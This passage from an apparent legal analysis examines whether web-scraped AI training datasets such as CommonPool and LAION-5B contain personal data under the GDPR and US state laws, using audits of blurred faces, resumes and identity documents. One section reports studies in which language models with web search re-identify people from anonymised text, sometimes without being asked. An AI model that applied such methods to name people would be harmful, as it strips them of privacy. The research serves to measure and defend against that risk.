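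Deleting the table does not solve this, because each picture has an identifier that matches its row in the table, and anyone can download the table again. In effect, the curators published the kind of key that Deloitte did not have in *SRB*.

An image may still be available online even if the script failed to download it. The auditors could open some images by hand after websites had blocked the script. They also searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for a random sample of 1,000 failed links and found records for 213.

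### One photograph in four versions

Suppose a man photographs a friend in a plain grey raincoat at an outdoor market. He posts the picture on his blog with an article that names her, and a scraper copies the picture. Whether the copy is anonymous depends on whether her face has been blurred and what other information the holder can access.

#### A missed face

The face detector SCRFD did not detect Ruvell's face because she was standing in the shade of an awning, but her face is sharp in the image. The caption is "Market day", and the address is missing.

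This copy is personal data on both grounds in the CNIL's Clearview decision, because people who know Ruvell can recognise her and others can compare her face with a picture with her name attached. It is personal data even though the compiler meant to blur her face and nobody knows which of the billions of pictures contain faces the blurring missed.

If her face were only 12 pixels wide, the answer would probably depend on whether people could still find a larger original.

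#### A blurred face with a name in the caption

The software has found Ruvell's face and the script has blurred it well. The caption reads "Dagny Ruvell buying onions in Tolsund".

Under the EDPB's draft, data that contain a person's name are clearly not anonymous, and an assessor doesn't need to examine them further. The blur prevents a face search from linking this copy to Ruvell, but anyone who reads the caption still learns who she is and what she was doing.

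The name in a caption may belong to somebody other than the person pictured, such as the photographer. This weakens the inference in individual cases but does not make the row anonymous. If the caption wrongly places Ruvell at the market, it is still information about her. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make little sense if inaccurate data were not personal.

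A very common name in a caption with no other details might not be enough to single anyone out. This caption also includes a town and an activity, and few people are likely to be called Dagny Ruvell.

#### A blurred face with a working link

The caption is again "Market day", but the row also includes a URL that still works. It links to the unblurred photograph on the friend's blog, in an article that names her.

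Identifying the person takes a few seconds and costs nothing, so the row is personal data for anyone who has it, including a developer whose staff never open the links.

A developer could delete the addresses, captions and identifiers and keep only the blurred pictures. That would make identification harder, but the developer could still find Ruvell's row in the public table by looking for a market scene with the same onions and awning. Searching 12.8 billion rows is much more work than clicking on a link, so it is less clear that this counts as a means reasonably likely to be used. The search becomes easier as image-search tools get cheaper, and the metadata already include numerical summaries of each picture's content that would help.

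#### A blurred face and nothing else

Ruvell's friend has since deleted his blog, and no archive kept a copy. The caption is "IMG_2041" and the file has no camera metadata. Only the image is left, showing a woman in a grey raincoat, her face blurred, beside a crate of onions.

There is a good case that this copy is anonymous. It fails the EDPB's No Record Isolation criterion because no other picture will show exactly the same scene, but like the answers to the cinema survey, it can still be anonymous if nobody can tell who it is about. It probably meets the No Linkage criterion, because no other version remains to match it with. Under the No Inference criterion, almost all anyone could learn from it is that an unidentified woman once bought onions.

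The 2016 experiments support this more than they first appear to. Even with a list of candidates to choose from, Oh and colleagues' system misidentified most people with blurred heads when the named photographs came from a different day. They concluded that covering a person's head with a black box in every photograph seems truly effective if the named photographs come from other events. A stranger who finds Ruvell's picture has no list of candidates. Software might suggest a name, but the stranger couldn't tell whether it was right, and under the EDPB's draft, an attacker who can't tell correct guesses from wrong ones has not identified anybody.

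Some compilers of newer datasets also blur faces more carefully than CommonPool's curators did. *BMD-45* (2026) describes a collection of traffic camera images whose compilers used a detector based on SCRFD. They corrected the lighting first, searched each image in sections and at several scales, and enlarged every box by 20% before blurring it. Their method targets the small and badly lit faces that SCRFD tended to miss in CommonPool. They write that, according to earlier research, such blurring "substantially reduces re-identification risk". They did not test this themselves, and reducing a risk does not necessarily make it insignificant.

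The most serious objection is that people who know Ruvell might recognise her despite the blur. Her husband might know her by her raincoat, the way she stands and the market where she shops every Saturday, and an assessor has to take him into account if a compiler publishes the picture. Whether the picture still counts as anonymised probably depends on how ordinary she looks. If she wears a plain coat and stands in a common pose, even her husband may only be able to say that it could be her, but the blur would hardly matter if she wore a hand-knitted hat that everyone in Tolsund knows. The objection carries much less weight if a company keeps the picture on a secure server.

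So a picture like this one can be anonymous, but CommonPool as published contains no such rows, because its curators accepted only images with captions and supplied a web address for each. A row can come close only by accident, when the caption is meaningless and the original has disappeared from the web. Then only people who downloaded the picture in time still have it. Most of them probably have the blurred version, but anyone who switched off the blurring has a picture showing Ruvell's face and could pass it on.

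A company that holds only the blurred version would also have to repeat its assessment from time to time. Another shopper may post a photograph from the same morning that shows Ruvell's face and gives her name. Someone could then compare two pictures from the same event, a setting in which Oh and colleagues' system recognised 86.7% of people despite the blur. Her raincoat could be enough to identify her and make the company's copy personal data again.

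## Resumes and identity documents in scraped data

Blurring a face can occasionally make a photograph of a market anonymous, but not a picture of a resume, because the text around the portrait usually gives the applicant's name, employer and telephone number. CommonPool's curators had no filter for such documents. Hong and colleagues looked for them in the small version of the pool, a random sample of one thousandth of the full dataset.

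### From 3,770 matches to 168 resumes

The auditors used optical character recognition (OCR) to make the text in images searchable. They looked for "resume", "curriculum vitae", "cv" and "cover letter", skipped samples with filler such as "lorem ipsum", and checked the rest by hand. Their counts include cover letters.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in the small version | 12.8 million | |
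| Contain one of the keywords | 3,770 | 0.03% |
| Downloaded successfully | 3,634 | 96% |
| Legible and not visibly fake | 805 | 22% |
| Matched to a real person's public profile | 168 | 21% |

In the last stage, the auditors looked for a LinkedIn profile, a Facebook page or a news article with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a middle name, job title, city, university or graduation year. This excluded resume templates, which often describe invented people.

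Multiplying 168 by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such images in the full pool. The audit's 95% confidence interval, 136,000 to 200,000, accounts only for random sampling error.

Hong and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because the search missed resumes at several stages. Many resumes have only the applicant's name at the top, and a German *Lebenslauf* contains none of the keywords. The OCR program also fails to read some words. Some of the 637 legible resumes that the auditors could not match probably describe real people with private profiles or none. A separate search of the captions found about 14,000 more possible cases, too many to check by hand. But there may be somewhat fewer people than images, since 20 of the 168 resumes had copies on several image-hosting sites.

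### What the documents contained

Most of the 168 resumes included a telephone number, an email address, the person's education and a physical address. Of the 112 with an address, 11 identified it as a home and 6 as a workplace. Many included a photograph or a date and place of birth, and a few included a passport or driving licence number. Some mentioned marital status, religion, race, height and weight, a disability or a criminal record. Article 9 of the GDPR covers health, religion and ethnic origin as well as biometric data, so some of these resumes come under the same strict rules as Clearview's face vectors.

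The resumes also contained other people's details, including referees' contact information, a father's name and children's dates of birth. Those people have their own data protection rights, and deleting the applicant's name does not protect them. A referee's name may also help identify the applicant.

Three sites hosted 134 of the 168 images: bing.net (54), pinimg.com, which serves pictures for Pinterest (53), and slidesharecdn.com (27). None of these is a recruitment site, and the auditors often could not tell whether the applicant had uploaded the resume. The addresses were most often in India or the United States, but a substantial number were in the European Union.

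The auditors also found identity documents by searching for keywords and for text that looked like an identity number. They saw credit cards with the holder's full name and security code, American driving licences and social security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, but the auditors also found children's birth certificates and a child's passport. Some pictures showed fake documents, with captions about how to generate or buy card numbers. Hong and colleagues did not estimate how many genuine identity documents the full pool contains.

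Researchers traced one social security number in CommonPool to a military document posted on a social media account in the person's name. CommonPool's copy of the document came from a different image-hosting site, where it would have stayed online even if the person had deleted the post.

### Why deleting the name is not enough

A passport scan plainly identifies its holder. Deleting names, telephone numbers and email addresses from resumes may not anonymise them, because ordinary details can identify people in combination, as researchers have known for decades. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount some of this history in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together are unique for 87% of Americans. This is plausible because eighty years contain about 29,000 possible dates of birth, or 58,000 combinations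 with two genders, and most ZIP codes have fewer inhabitants than that. Narayanan and Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times are enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset.

When a person's details match a record in a dataset, the match could be a coincidence, since somebody outside the dataset might fit equally well. In 2019, Rocher and colleagues published a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be the right person, taking the whole population into account. Researchers now use it to test text filters.

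A resume without a name may still contain all three of Sweeney's details. Even without them, a career can narrow the field quickly. Suppose a compiler has deleted the name and contact details from the resume of Edda Marholt, a hydrologist at Quellmar Waterworks in the city of Quellmar, who graduated in 2011. Her country has 6 million people in work. (Marholt, the city and all the figures are invented for illustration.)

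| Detail on the resume | Share of the remaining people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,000,000 |
| Works in Quellmar | 1 in 50 | 120,000 |
| Works for Quellmar Waterworks | 1 in 150 | 800 |
| Is a hydrologist | 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Graduated in 2011 | 1 in 8 | 1 |

6,000,000 ÷ (50 × 150 × 100 × 8) = 1

Each share applies only to the people left at that step. Multiplying nationwide shares would give the wrong answer because the details are related. One in 100 employees of the waterworks is a hydrologist, but the nationwide share might be one in 10,000.

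A unique combination of facts identifies Marholt only if somebody can connect it to her, as the EDPB's example of the cinema survey showed. For a resume this is often easy, because people publish the same facts about themselves on professional networking sites. A search for hydrologists at Quellmar Waterworks might return eight profiles, only one of which gives 2011 as the graduation year. Marholt's colleagues could recognise her from the resume without searching.

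The audit doesn't show how many resumes could be traced without names, because the auditors made their 168 successful matches by starting with each applicant's name and using the other details to confirm the match.

### Which deletions would restore a crowd

The compiler could delete more details, until the resume fits many people besides Marholt. The next table is based on the assumption that her country has 600 hydrologists, of whom 20 graduated in 2011 and 200 in the same decade. Two of the 2011 graduates work in Quellmar.

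| Also deleted from the nameless resume | People who fit | Remaining use |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | Nearly everything, since the employer's name gives the city away |
| Employer | 2 | Studying the local job market |
| Graduation year | 8 | Studying who works where, but not how careers progress |
| Employer and city | 20 | Linking qualifications and experience to jobs |
| Employer and city, with the year replaced by the decade | 200 | The same, with a rougher idea of career stage |

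The GDPR sets no minimum size for the group within which a person counts as anonymous, but being one of eight colleagues gives Marholt little protection. If the resume mentions a disability, anyone at the waterworks may know which of the eight has it.

These figures also assume that the resume contains nothing else, but real resumes list earlier jobs, courses, languages and hobbies. If only one of the 20 hydrologists who graduated in 2011 used to work on a fishing boat, that line identifies the person even after the employer and city have been deleted.

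Some compilers of career data have removed much more than names. *JobResQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models understand resumes and job descriptions, keeps the job titles and skills that software extracts from each resume and replaces all other extracted details with placeholders such as "[NAME]". The resulting resumes can be used to ask whether a candidate's skills suit a job, but not whether the candidate studied at a particular university. An unusual sequence of job titles could still identify one person.

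*VCBench* (2025), a benchmark built on the careers of company founders, keeps more detail. Its compilers removed names, companies, places and dates, but kept how long each job lasted, in broad ranges, and how prestigious the founder's university was. They also grouped industries into 61 clusters with at least ten founders in each. A founder could still be the only one in a cluster with a particular education and career, because the minimum applies only to industry. The compilers did consider attackers who use language models with web search.

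Editing would be less practical in CommonPool, where a resume is a picture. The compiler would have to paint over the right words in each image, and the web address in the same row would still lead to the unedited original. Removing the whole row is simpler, though the compiler still has to find the resumes first. Removal does very little harm to a general image model, and Hong and colleagues doubt that a developer could justify needing 136,000 people's resumes to train such a model.

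### How text filters work and where they fail

Most text filters combine two methods, the first of which is to search for patterns. An American social security number, for instance, has three digits, then two, then four, often with hyphens between them. Such rules are fast and work in any language, but they also match part numbers and order codes. Credit card numbers include a check digit that helps rule out false matches, although one in ten random strings of the right length still passes the check.

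Names have no fixed pattern, so filters find them with a named entity recogniser, a model trained on texts in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations. The model can learn that the word after "Dear Dr" is probably a surname, but it makes mistakes with unusual names, brands and fictional characters, such as "Peter Pan", which the auditors had to discard from their results.

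Text inside a picture needs a third tool, an OCR program, because neither method can check words that the program has not read. Hong and colleagues tried four OCR programs on 100 random CommonPool images. The best found 68.4% of the legible words, and the worst found 7.8%. If the best program missed words independently of one another, it would read both parts of a two-word name less than half the time (0.684 × 0.684 ≈ 0.47), though its errors probably cluster in poor images. Low resolution is a particular problem for resumes. If the download script shrinks an A4 page to a height of 512 pixels, ten-point type is only about 6 pixels high. Software may then fail to read the copy even though anyone can read the original online.

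In the audit, Microsoft's filter Presidio flagged names. It also flagged possible government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and in the text of 2,800 images, and possible financial account numbers in 1,800 captions and 1,200 images. Some of these were random strings of digits and letters. The auditors couldn't measure how many real details Presidio had missed.

#### Measuring what the filters miss

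Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, measured this with invented texts, for which they knew the right answers. They drew 100 profiles from American census data and added details such as names and telephone numbers. A language model then worked each profile into a text set in a medical appointment, a meeting or a chatbot conversation. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a telephone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation, state and date of birth.

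After a filter had cleaned the text, the researchers used another language model to try to recover the details. They counted a person as re-identified if this model recovered the direct identifier, or if the recovered details gave a better than one in five chance of picking the right person from the US population, as estimated by Rocher and colleagues' model. The table shows the share of people re-identified.

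| Filter | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial filter) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, instructed to remove personal details | 26% | 58% | 19% |

Unusual forms included slang and partly masked numbers. Resumes mostly state details plainly, so the texts in the first column are probably the closest to them. In those texts, the filters removed the direct identifiers in most cases, and the remaining risk came mainly from combinations like Marholt's. Azure did best overall, but it also deleted a lot of harmless text. In a smaller test with plainly stated details, Presidio left 48% of people re-identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. The other two filters did about equally well in all three languages.

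These percentages are useful for comparing filters, but they don't show what share of resumes would remain identifiable, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people whose details made them easy to identify, and nobody looked for a real person. They also tested a more elaborate method, in which one language model repeatedly attacks the text and another rewrites it. It left only 2% of people re-identifiable from plainly stated details when the researchers told it exactly which details to look for, but 56% when it used Presidio's general list. Compilers of scraped text can't give such exact instructions, since they don't know in advance what people have written about themselves.

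### Language models that put names to texts

Recent experiments have gone further and asked language models to name real people. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. Software summarised each user's posts and removed names, account names and links. A language model with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

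In a larger experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, after removing direct identifiers from the accounts. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of these people's accounts. An older method, adapted from the Netflix study, found 0.1%. A LinkedIn profile contains much the same information as a resume, so somebody with a scraped resume might use it to find what the applicant has written under a pseudonym.

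*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested texts closer to a career history. The researchers chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages. A language model used these people's real biographies to write fictional interviews about how they use AI at work. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, and blocked search results from the Reddit forum. Of the 15 model configurations they tried, the best five each correctly named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

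Three models whose weights anyone can download also named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. A model that has learned from a web page may therefore still supply a person's name after the page is gone. This weakens the argument that a text or picture is anonymous because nobody can connect it to a person once the relevant page has disappeared.

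The models in this experiment also rated their confidence. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of suggested names were correct, but among names given with high confidence, 89% to 97% were. An attacker could therefore rely on the high-confidence names and ignore the rest. This matters because the EDPB's draft discounts guesses when nobody can tell whether they are right.

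Wen and Li also compared defences on 143 interviews, chosen from those in which at least one configuration had already succeeded. The table gives the average success rate of 12 configurations.

| Defence, in addition to removing direct identifiers | Correctly named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masking with Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a specially trained model considers revealing | 35.1% |
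| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

In 85.3% of these interviews, at least one configuration still named the right person after masking with Presidio. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a description of somebody's role, project and years of work may contain no name to mask. The last defence did best on average, but it depends on the attacker giving that instruction. Providers can build similar restrictions into their own services, but these may not stay in place when somebody runs a downloaded model. Two of the five best configurations used downloadable models.

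*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes link a text to a person without being asked to identify anyone. This supports the regulators' warning that identification can happen by accident. In the hardest version of the Netflix problem, which gave the least information about each person, the models identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older method.

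The main weakness of this evidence is how the people were selected. Lermen and colleagues say that users who link to their own profiles are probably easier to find than most, and Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as the risk for the general population. The 168 resumes in the audit have the same bias, however, because the auditors counted only people with a public profile. None of the experiments tested scraped resumes directly, but this shared bias makes them a reasonable guide to the risk of identification from those 168. They are a poor guide to the risk for somebody who has never appeared online.

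Defences against re-identification may improve. Li and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, describe a system that masks revealing passages and then rewrites them, keeping as much useful content as possible. Of the methods they compared that lack formal privacy guarantees, this one led to the fewest identifications by models with web search. But they point out that the details that identify people are often the ones that make a text worth analysing. A resume is an extreme case, since an employer wants to know what distinguishes one applicant from the others.

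### The objection that resumes are meant to be seen

People write resumes for strangers to read, and many post them online hoping to be contacted, so it may seem odd for data protection law to protect them from being identified. Hong and colleagues partly agree. They think it may be reasonable to expect people's professional experience to be public, particularly as some of the resumes were uploaded from LinkedIn accounts in the applicants' own names.

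A resume doesn't become anonymous because the applicant wants to be found. Posting it openly makes it easier to tell whose it is. The applicant's wish to be found might make a particular use of the resume acceptable, but the resume would still be personal data.

When a company relies on legitimate interest, applicants' reasonable expectations affect whether its interest outweighs theirs. A service that shows resumes to recruiters does roughly what the applicants wanted, but few of them would expect a developer to train an image model on their resumes. Most of the resumes whose dates the auditors could trace were online before 2022, when hardly anyone could have had generative AI in mind. The GDPR's exception for details such as religion or a disability that a person has "manifestly made public" applies only if that person published them. Some American state laws exclude information that people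 have lawfully made public, under certain conditions, so the fact that a resume was public may carry more weight there.

The claim that applicants made their resumes public is at most an argument about lawful use, and it covers only what they chose to publish about themselves. A resume sent to one employer may end up on an image-hosting site without the applicant's knowledge. It may also name referees, who may have agreed only to take a telephone call from that employer, and list under "dependants" the birth dates of children who never agreed to be included.

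## LAION-5B and datasets released as lists of links

CommonPool's curators published it as a table of links to resumes and photographs, without the files themselves. The publisher of such a table can argue that any personal data are in the pictures, which somebody else holds. LAION, a German non-profit research organisation, makes much the same argument about LAION-5B, CommonPool's 2022 predecessor.

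### Withdrawal and reissue

LAION-5B has 5.85 billion rows, which LAION drew from Common Crawl. Each row holds an image's web address, its caption and details such as the image's dimensions, the caption's language and a score for how well the caption matches the image. According to Hong and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

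LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion rows. Users now have to state their affiliation and agree to use the dataset for research.

### The index argument

LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION downloaded the pictures, scored how well they matched their captions and then discarded them, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them again. LAION therefore says that it has no originals to remove, and tells people who want a picture off the web to contact the site that hosts it. PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023) reports that LAION's lawyers gave a photographer the same answer in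 a copyright dispute: "There are simply no pictures that could be deleted."

LAION accepts some duties and acknowledges that some rows contain personal data, a narrower position than its slogan that the dataset is an index. It invites EU citizens to request removal if the picture or its address shows them, and promises to delete verified entries from its current data and future releases. LAION's *PRIVACY POLICY* names the organisation as the responsible controller and offers a form for removing images from the datasets. Most of the policy is about visitors to LAION's website, so this isn't a clear admission that LAION is the controller for every row.

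### Medical photographs and children's photographs

On 16 September 2022, an artist who uses the name Lapine said on Twitter that LAION-5B included a photograph of Lapine's face from a medical file. A doctor had taken it in 2013, and Lapine had signed a form consenting to its use by the doctor only. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, the doctor died in 2018, and Lapine assumes that somebody then stole the pictures and put them online.

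A LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Lapine could still have asked LAION to delete the link, but The Decoder wrote that this would probably fail. At the time, LAION processed such requests only if the image was linked to details such as a name, telephone number or address. Neither The Decoder nor Hong and colleagues report that LAION deleted the link.

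That condition was hard to defend because a clear photograph of a face can be personal data even without a name, as the CNIL explained in its Clearview decision. LAION's current rule no longer includes it.

The second case ended in removal. On 10 June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states through LAION-5B. Some captions or web addresses contained the child's name. One photograph showed a two-year-old with her newborn sister, and its caption and embedded information gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital. The organisation had reviewed fewer than 5,850 rows, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. The total is very likely much higher, but nobody can estimate it from the 170 without knowing how the organisation chose those rows.

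On 3 July, Human Rights Watch reported similar findings about Australian children, including details of when and where some of the photographs were taken.

LAION confirmed that the Brazilian photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, and that doing so was the most effective protection. By 3 September, Human Rights Watch had counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, and it confirmed that the pictures it had reported were gone from the new dataset. LAION, however, said that it had received 399 links, found private information behind only some of them, and removed every match as a precaution.

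Many of the Brazilian photographs did not seem to be findable through an ordinary online search, so LAION-5B's links made them easier to find.

### One row, piece by piece

Suppose a primary school posts a photograph of a new pupil on its website, and a dataset's table of links includes the photograph's URL. Whether the table contains personal data depends on what is in that row and where the link leads.

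#### A name in the caption

The caption "Emrik Tovald's first day at school in Brennholt" is information about a named child. The publisher holds and distributes the caption itself, so it makes no difference that the picture is stored elsewhere.

LAION says that a name found only in a caption is not personal data if the picture doesn't show that person. This may be right for a very common name under a photograph of a lake, but it fails as a general rule. Article 4(1) of the GDPR lists a name as an identifier and does not require a picture of the person. A caption such as "Emrik Tovald's hospital bed" reveals something about him even if the bed is empty. LAION's rule would also give an odd result for a scanned resume without a photograph, which is entirely about the applicant but doesn't show them.

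Another answer on the same page supports the opposite conclusion. In it, LAION describes captions as metadata and gives a name appearing in "a URL or associated metadata" as an example of personal data.

#### A name in the address

Even if the caption is only "IMG_0312", the image's web address may end in a file name like "emrik-tovald-first-day". The address may also contain a profile name, a date or the name of a family blog. The publisher distributes these addresses as text, along with the captions. Software that checks only captions will miss these details, and a name finder trained on ordinary sentences may not recognise a name in a file name.

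#### A link that opens a face

Suppose the caption and address reveal nothing about Emrik, but the link opens a clear photograph of him at the school gate. The index argument is more plausible here, because the publisher holds only a string of characters that describes nobody.

Breyer's IP address and Scania's vehicle numbers did not describe anybody either, but they were personal data for someone who could reasonably link them to a person. Opening a link takes far less effort than the research the CJEU considered reasonable in *OC v Commission*, and this link leads to a recognisable picture of Emrik. The address is therefore probably personal data for users who can open it and, under *Scania*, indirectly for the publisher who supplies it. Some doubt remains because none of these rulings concerned a link to a picture.

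Article 17(2) of the GDPR, which LAION's privacy policy repeats, applies to a controller that has published personal data and has to erase them. The controller must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants "any links to, or copy or replication of" the data erased. This suggests that an erasure request can cover a link even when its holder has no copy of the data.

LAION also had to download each image to score it, so it temporarily processed the images themselves, whether or not the table of links it published counts as anonymised.

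#### A dead link

The school later deletes the photograph. This is common: 21.4% of the links in the audit's sample of CommonPool failed in April 2025, about 26 months after the curators had downloaded the pictures. If links fail at a steady rate, the monthly loss is:

1 − (1 − 0.214)^(1/26) ≈ 0.9%

In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on Hugging Face about LAION's datasets, alexjc says their links die at a similar rate, about 1% a month. At 0.9% a month, half of a table's links would be dead after a little over six years.

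The captions and metadata remain in the table. If the caption names Emrik, the row is still personal data, and the school can't change that because the caption is in the publisher's file. LAION's advice to contact the hosting site therefore helps only with the picture.

A link can also fail for the download script and still work for other people. In the audit, 19.0% of the failures, or about 4% of all links, were due to a lack of access permission. A row is arguably anonymous if its text identifies nobody and no copy of the picture survives, but a failed download alone doesn't prove that.

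### Who is responsible for which step

The publisher chooses the web archive, extracts image links and captions, filters them and puts the table online. Each downloader selects rows, collects the pictures from the websites, stores them and decides how to use them. The publisher's and the downloaders' activities are both processing if they involve personal data.

The downloader also scrapes later, when a website's owner may have changed the rules. Common Crawl respects robots.txt files, but the archive files used to build CommonPool end in 2022, and many sites have restricted AI scrapers since then. Hong and colleagues report that the download tool respects opt-out tags on individual images but does not check a site's current robots.txt.

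Using somebody else's list doesn't exempt a company from data protection law. According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the draft guidelines on scraping cover organisations that train generative models on ready-made datasets as well as those that do their own scraping. Under the draft, each party's legal role depends on the facts. REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* notes that the guidelines exclude data brokers who only resell scraped datasets and don't train models. A publisher that only distributes a table might fall outside the guidelines for a similar reason, but the GDPR would still apply to any personal data in the table.

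LAION is probably not a joint controller for everything that downloaders do. To be one under *IAB Europe*, it would at least have to help determine why and how they use the pictures. LAION recommends a download tool, but users choose their own purposes. LAION is more naturally seen as responsible for the table, and each user for the pictures they download.

### What removing a link changes

If a publisher deletes Emrik's row, people who download the new table no longer receive his name or fetch his picture, but the deletion has much less effect on everything else.

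| Where the data are | Effect of deleting the row |
|---|---|
| The publisher's current table and later releases | The address and caption disappear |
| Older copies of the table | None, unless the holder also deletes the row |
| Other tables made from the same web archive | None |
| The website that hosts the picture | None |
| Pictures that users have already downloaded | None, unless the user deletes them |

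LAION acknowledges that it has no control over past releases that people share through torrents. It has urged holders of the old LAION-5B to compare their copy with Re-LAION-5B and delete whatever is missing from the new version, but they don't have to. The comparison doesn't reveal which of the missing rows are sensitive, because LAION removed tens of millions of others at the same time. CommonPool also overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so the row for a child's image may still be in CommonPool after LAION has deleted it.

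Deleting a picture at the source, as LAION recommends, stops future downloads through every table that contains the link, unless another site has copied the picture. A family in Emrik's position would need both remedies, and even then could not recall existing copies.

Removal also depends on people knowing that they are in the dataset. The paper that introduced LAION-5B directed people to a search tool, but the tool's website is no longer accessible. Hugging Face works with Spawning AI, a service that lets people search for their data and have it removed. Hong and colleagues doubt that such systems amount to meaningful consent, since most people have no reason to look.

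A publisher may refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair scientific research. That would be hard to argue for a single row, since LAION says that removing tens of millions of rows did not significantly affect the scale of its dataset.

### No ruling on lists of links

No data protection authority or court appears to have decided whether a published list of links and captions contains personal data. The closest thing to a regulator's view is in LAION's withdrawal notice. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) wrote that the illegal data had to be deleted immediately under Article 17 of the GDPR. That article covers only personal data, so if the commissioner meant the links, he regarded them as personal data. But he may have meant only the pictures that users had downloaded, and it is unclear from LAION's one-sentence summary which he meant.

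LAION does not appear in the subject indexes of the commissioner's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 (HmbBfDI, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023*, 2024; *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024*, 2025), and the table of contents of the 2025 report has no heading about it.

In early 2023, a user named alexjc demanded the removal of LAION's datasets from Hugging Face, partly because the platform keeps old versions after a deletion, and announced a complaint to the Austrian authority. A maintainer eventually closed and locked the discussion, with no decision from any authority.

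The German courts have ruled on LAION only in a copyright case. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) reports that the Hamburg Court of Appeal rejected a photographer's appeal over a picture that LAION had downloaded to create a dataset. Whether copyright law allowed LAION to copy a photograph does not affect whether a row in the dataset identifies the person pictured.

The CJEU's 2014 judgment in *Google Spain* is a better guide. Google also argued, in effect, that it only indexed what others had published. The court held that a search engine operator processes personal data when it automatically collects, stores and indexes web pages, even if it treats personal data no differently from other information. It also held that the operator may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the page itself lawfully stays online. This undermines another user's argument against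 alexjc that LAION had not collected data about anybody in particular. The comparison is limited because the court was concerned about the profile that results from searching for someone's name, and a link table does not assemble such a profile. That difference could affect how a court weighs LAION's interests against those of the people in the table, but it is a weak reason to say that the table contains no personal data.

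## United States law on de-identified and publicly available information

The United States has no general data protection statute like the GDPR and no single test of anonymity. Federal privacy law covers particular sectors, such as health care, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, pursues companies that mislead people about privacy. Many states also have their own privacy statutes.

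Scraped data may fall outside these state laws if the compiler can show that they are either de-identified, which roughly corresponds to anonymous data in the EU, or publicly available. The GDPR has no exclusion for publicly available information, whereas under some state laws that exclusion can apply even to information about a named person.

### De-identified data in California and Oregon

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) protects California residents. It applies to for-profit businesses that operate in the state and meet one of three thresholds: having annual revenue above $25 million (adjusted over time); buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Personal information is anything that someone could reasonably link, directly or indirectly,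 with a particular consumer or household. The statute lists images and employment history as examples.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026), an unsuccessful attempt to amend the CCPA, reproduces its definition of "deidentified". It must not be reasonably possible to link the information to a particular consumer or to learn anything about that person from it. The business that holds it must also do three things:

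1. take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the information with a consumer or household;
2. publicly commit to keeping it de-identified and not trying to re-identify it, except to test its own methods;
3. bind every recipient by contract to the same rules.

These conditions are part of the definition. If a business shares well-cleaned data without a contract, the data are not de-identified under the CCPA.

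The Oregon Legislature's *SB 619* (2023) has been in force since July 2024. It applies to anyone who does business in the state or serves its residents and who handles the personal data of at least 100,000 of them in a year. The threshold drops to 25,000 for those who earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling such data. Hong and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum revenue and has covered non-profits since 2025. They think a dataset of billions of items would easily include 100,000 Oregonians.

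Oregon's definition of de-identified data depends only on whether someone could reasonably link the data to a person or a person's device. Public.Law's *Controller’s use of deidentified data* (2023) sets out separate duties to promise publicly not to re-identify the data and to bind recipients by contract. A company that shares the data must also monitor whether recipients keep to the contract. A company that publishes unlinkable data without binding anyone would therefore hold de-identified data under Oregon's definition but break the state's rules on handling it.

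Oregon law also doesn't require companies to re-identify data to answer a request for access or deletion. They may refuse a request they can't reasonably match to personal data, as long as they don't use the data to recognise people and don't sell or voluntarily disclose them to third parties. This could help a developer who keeps a scraped dataset in-house, but not a compiler who puts one online.

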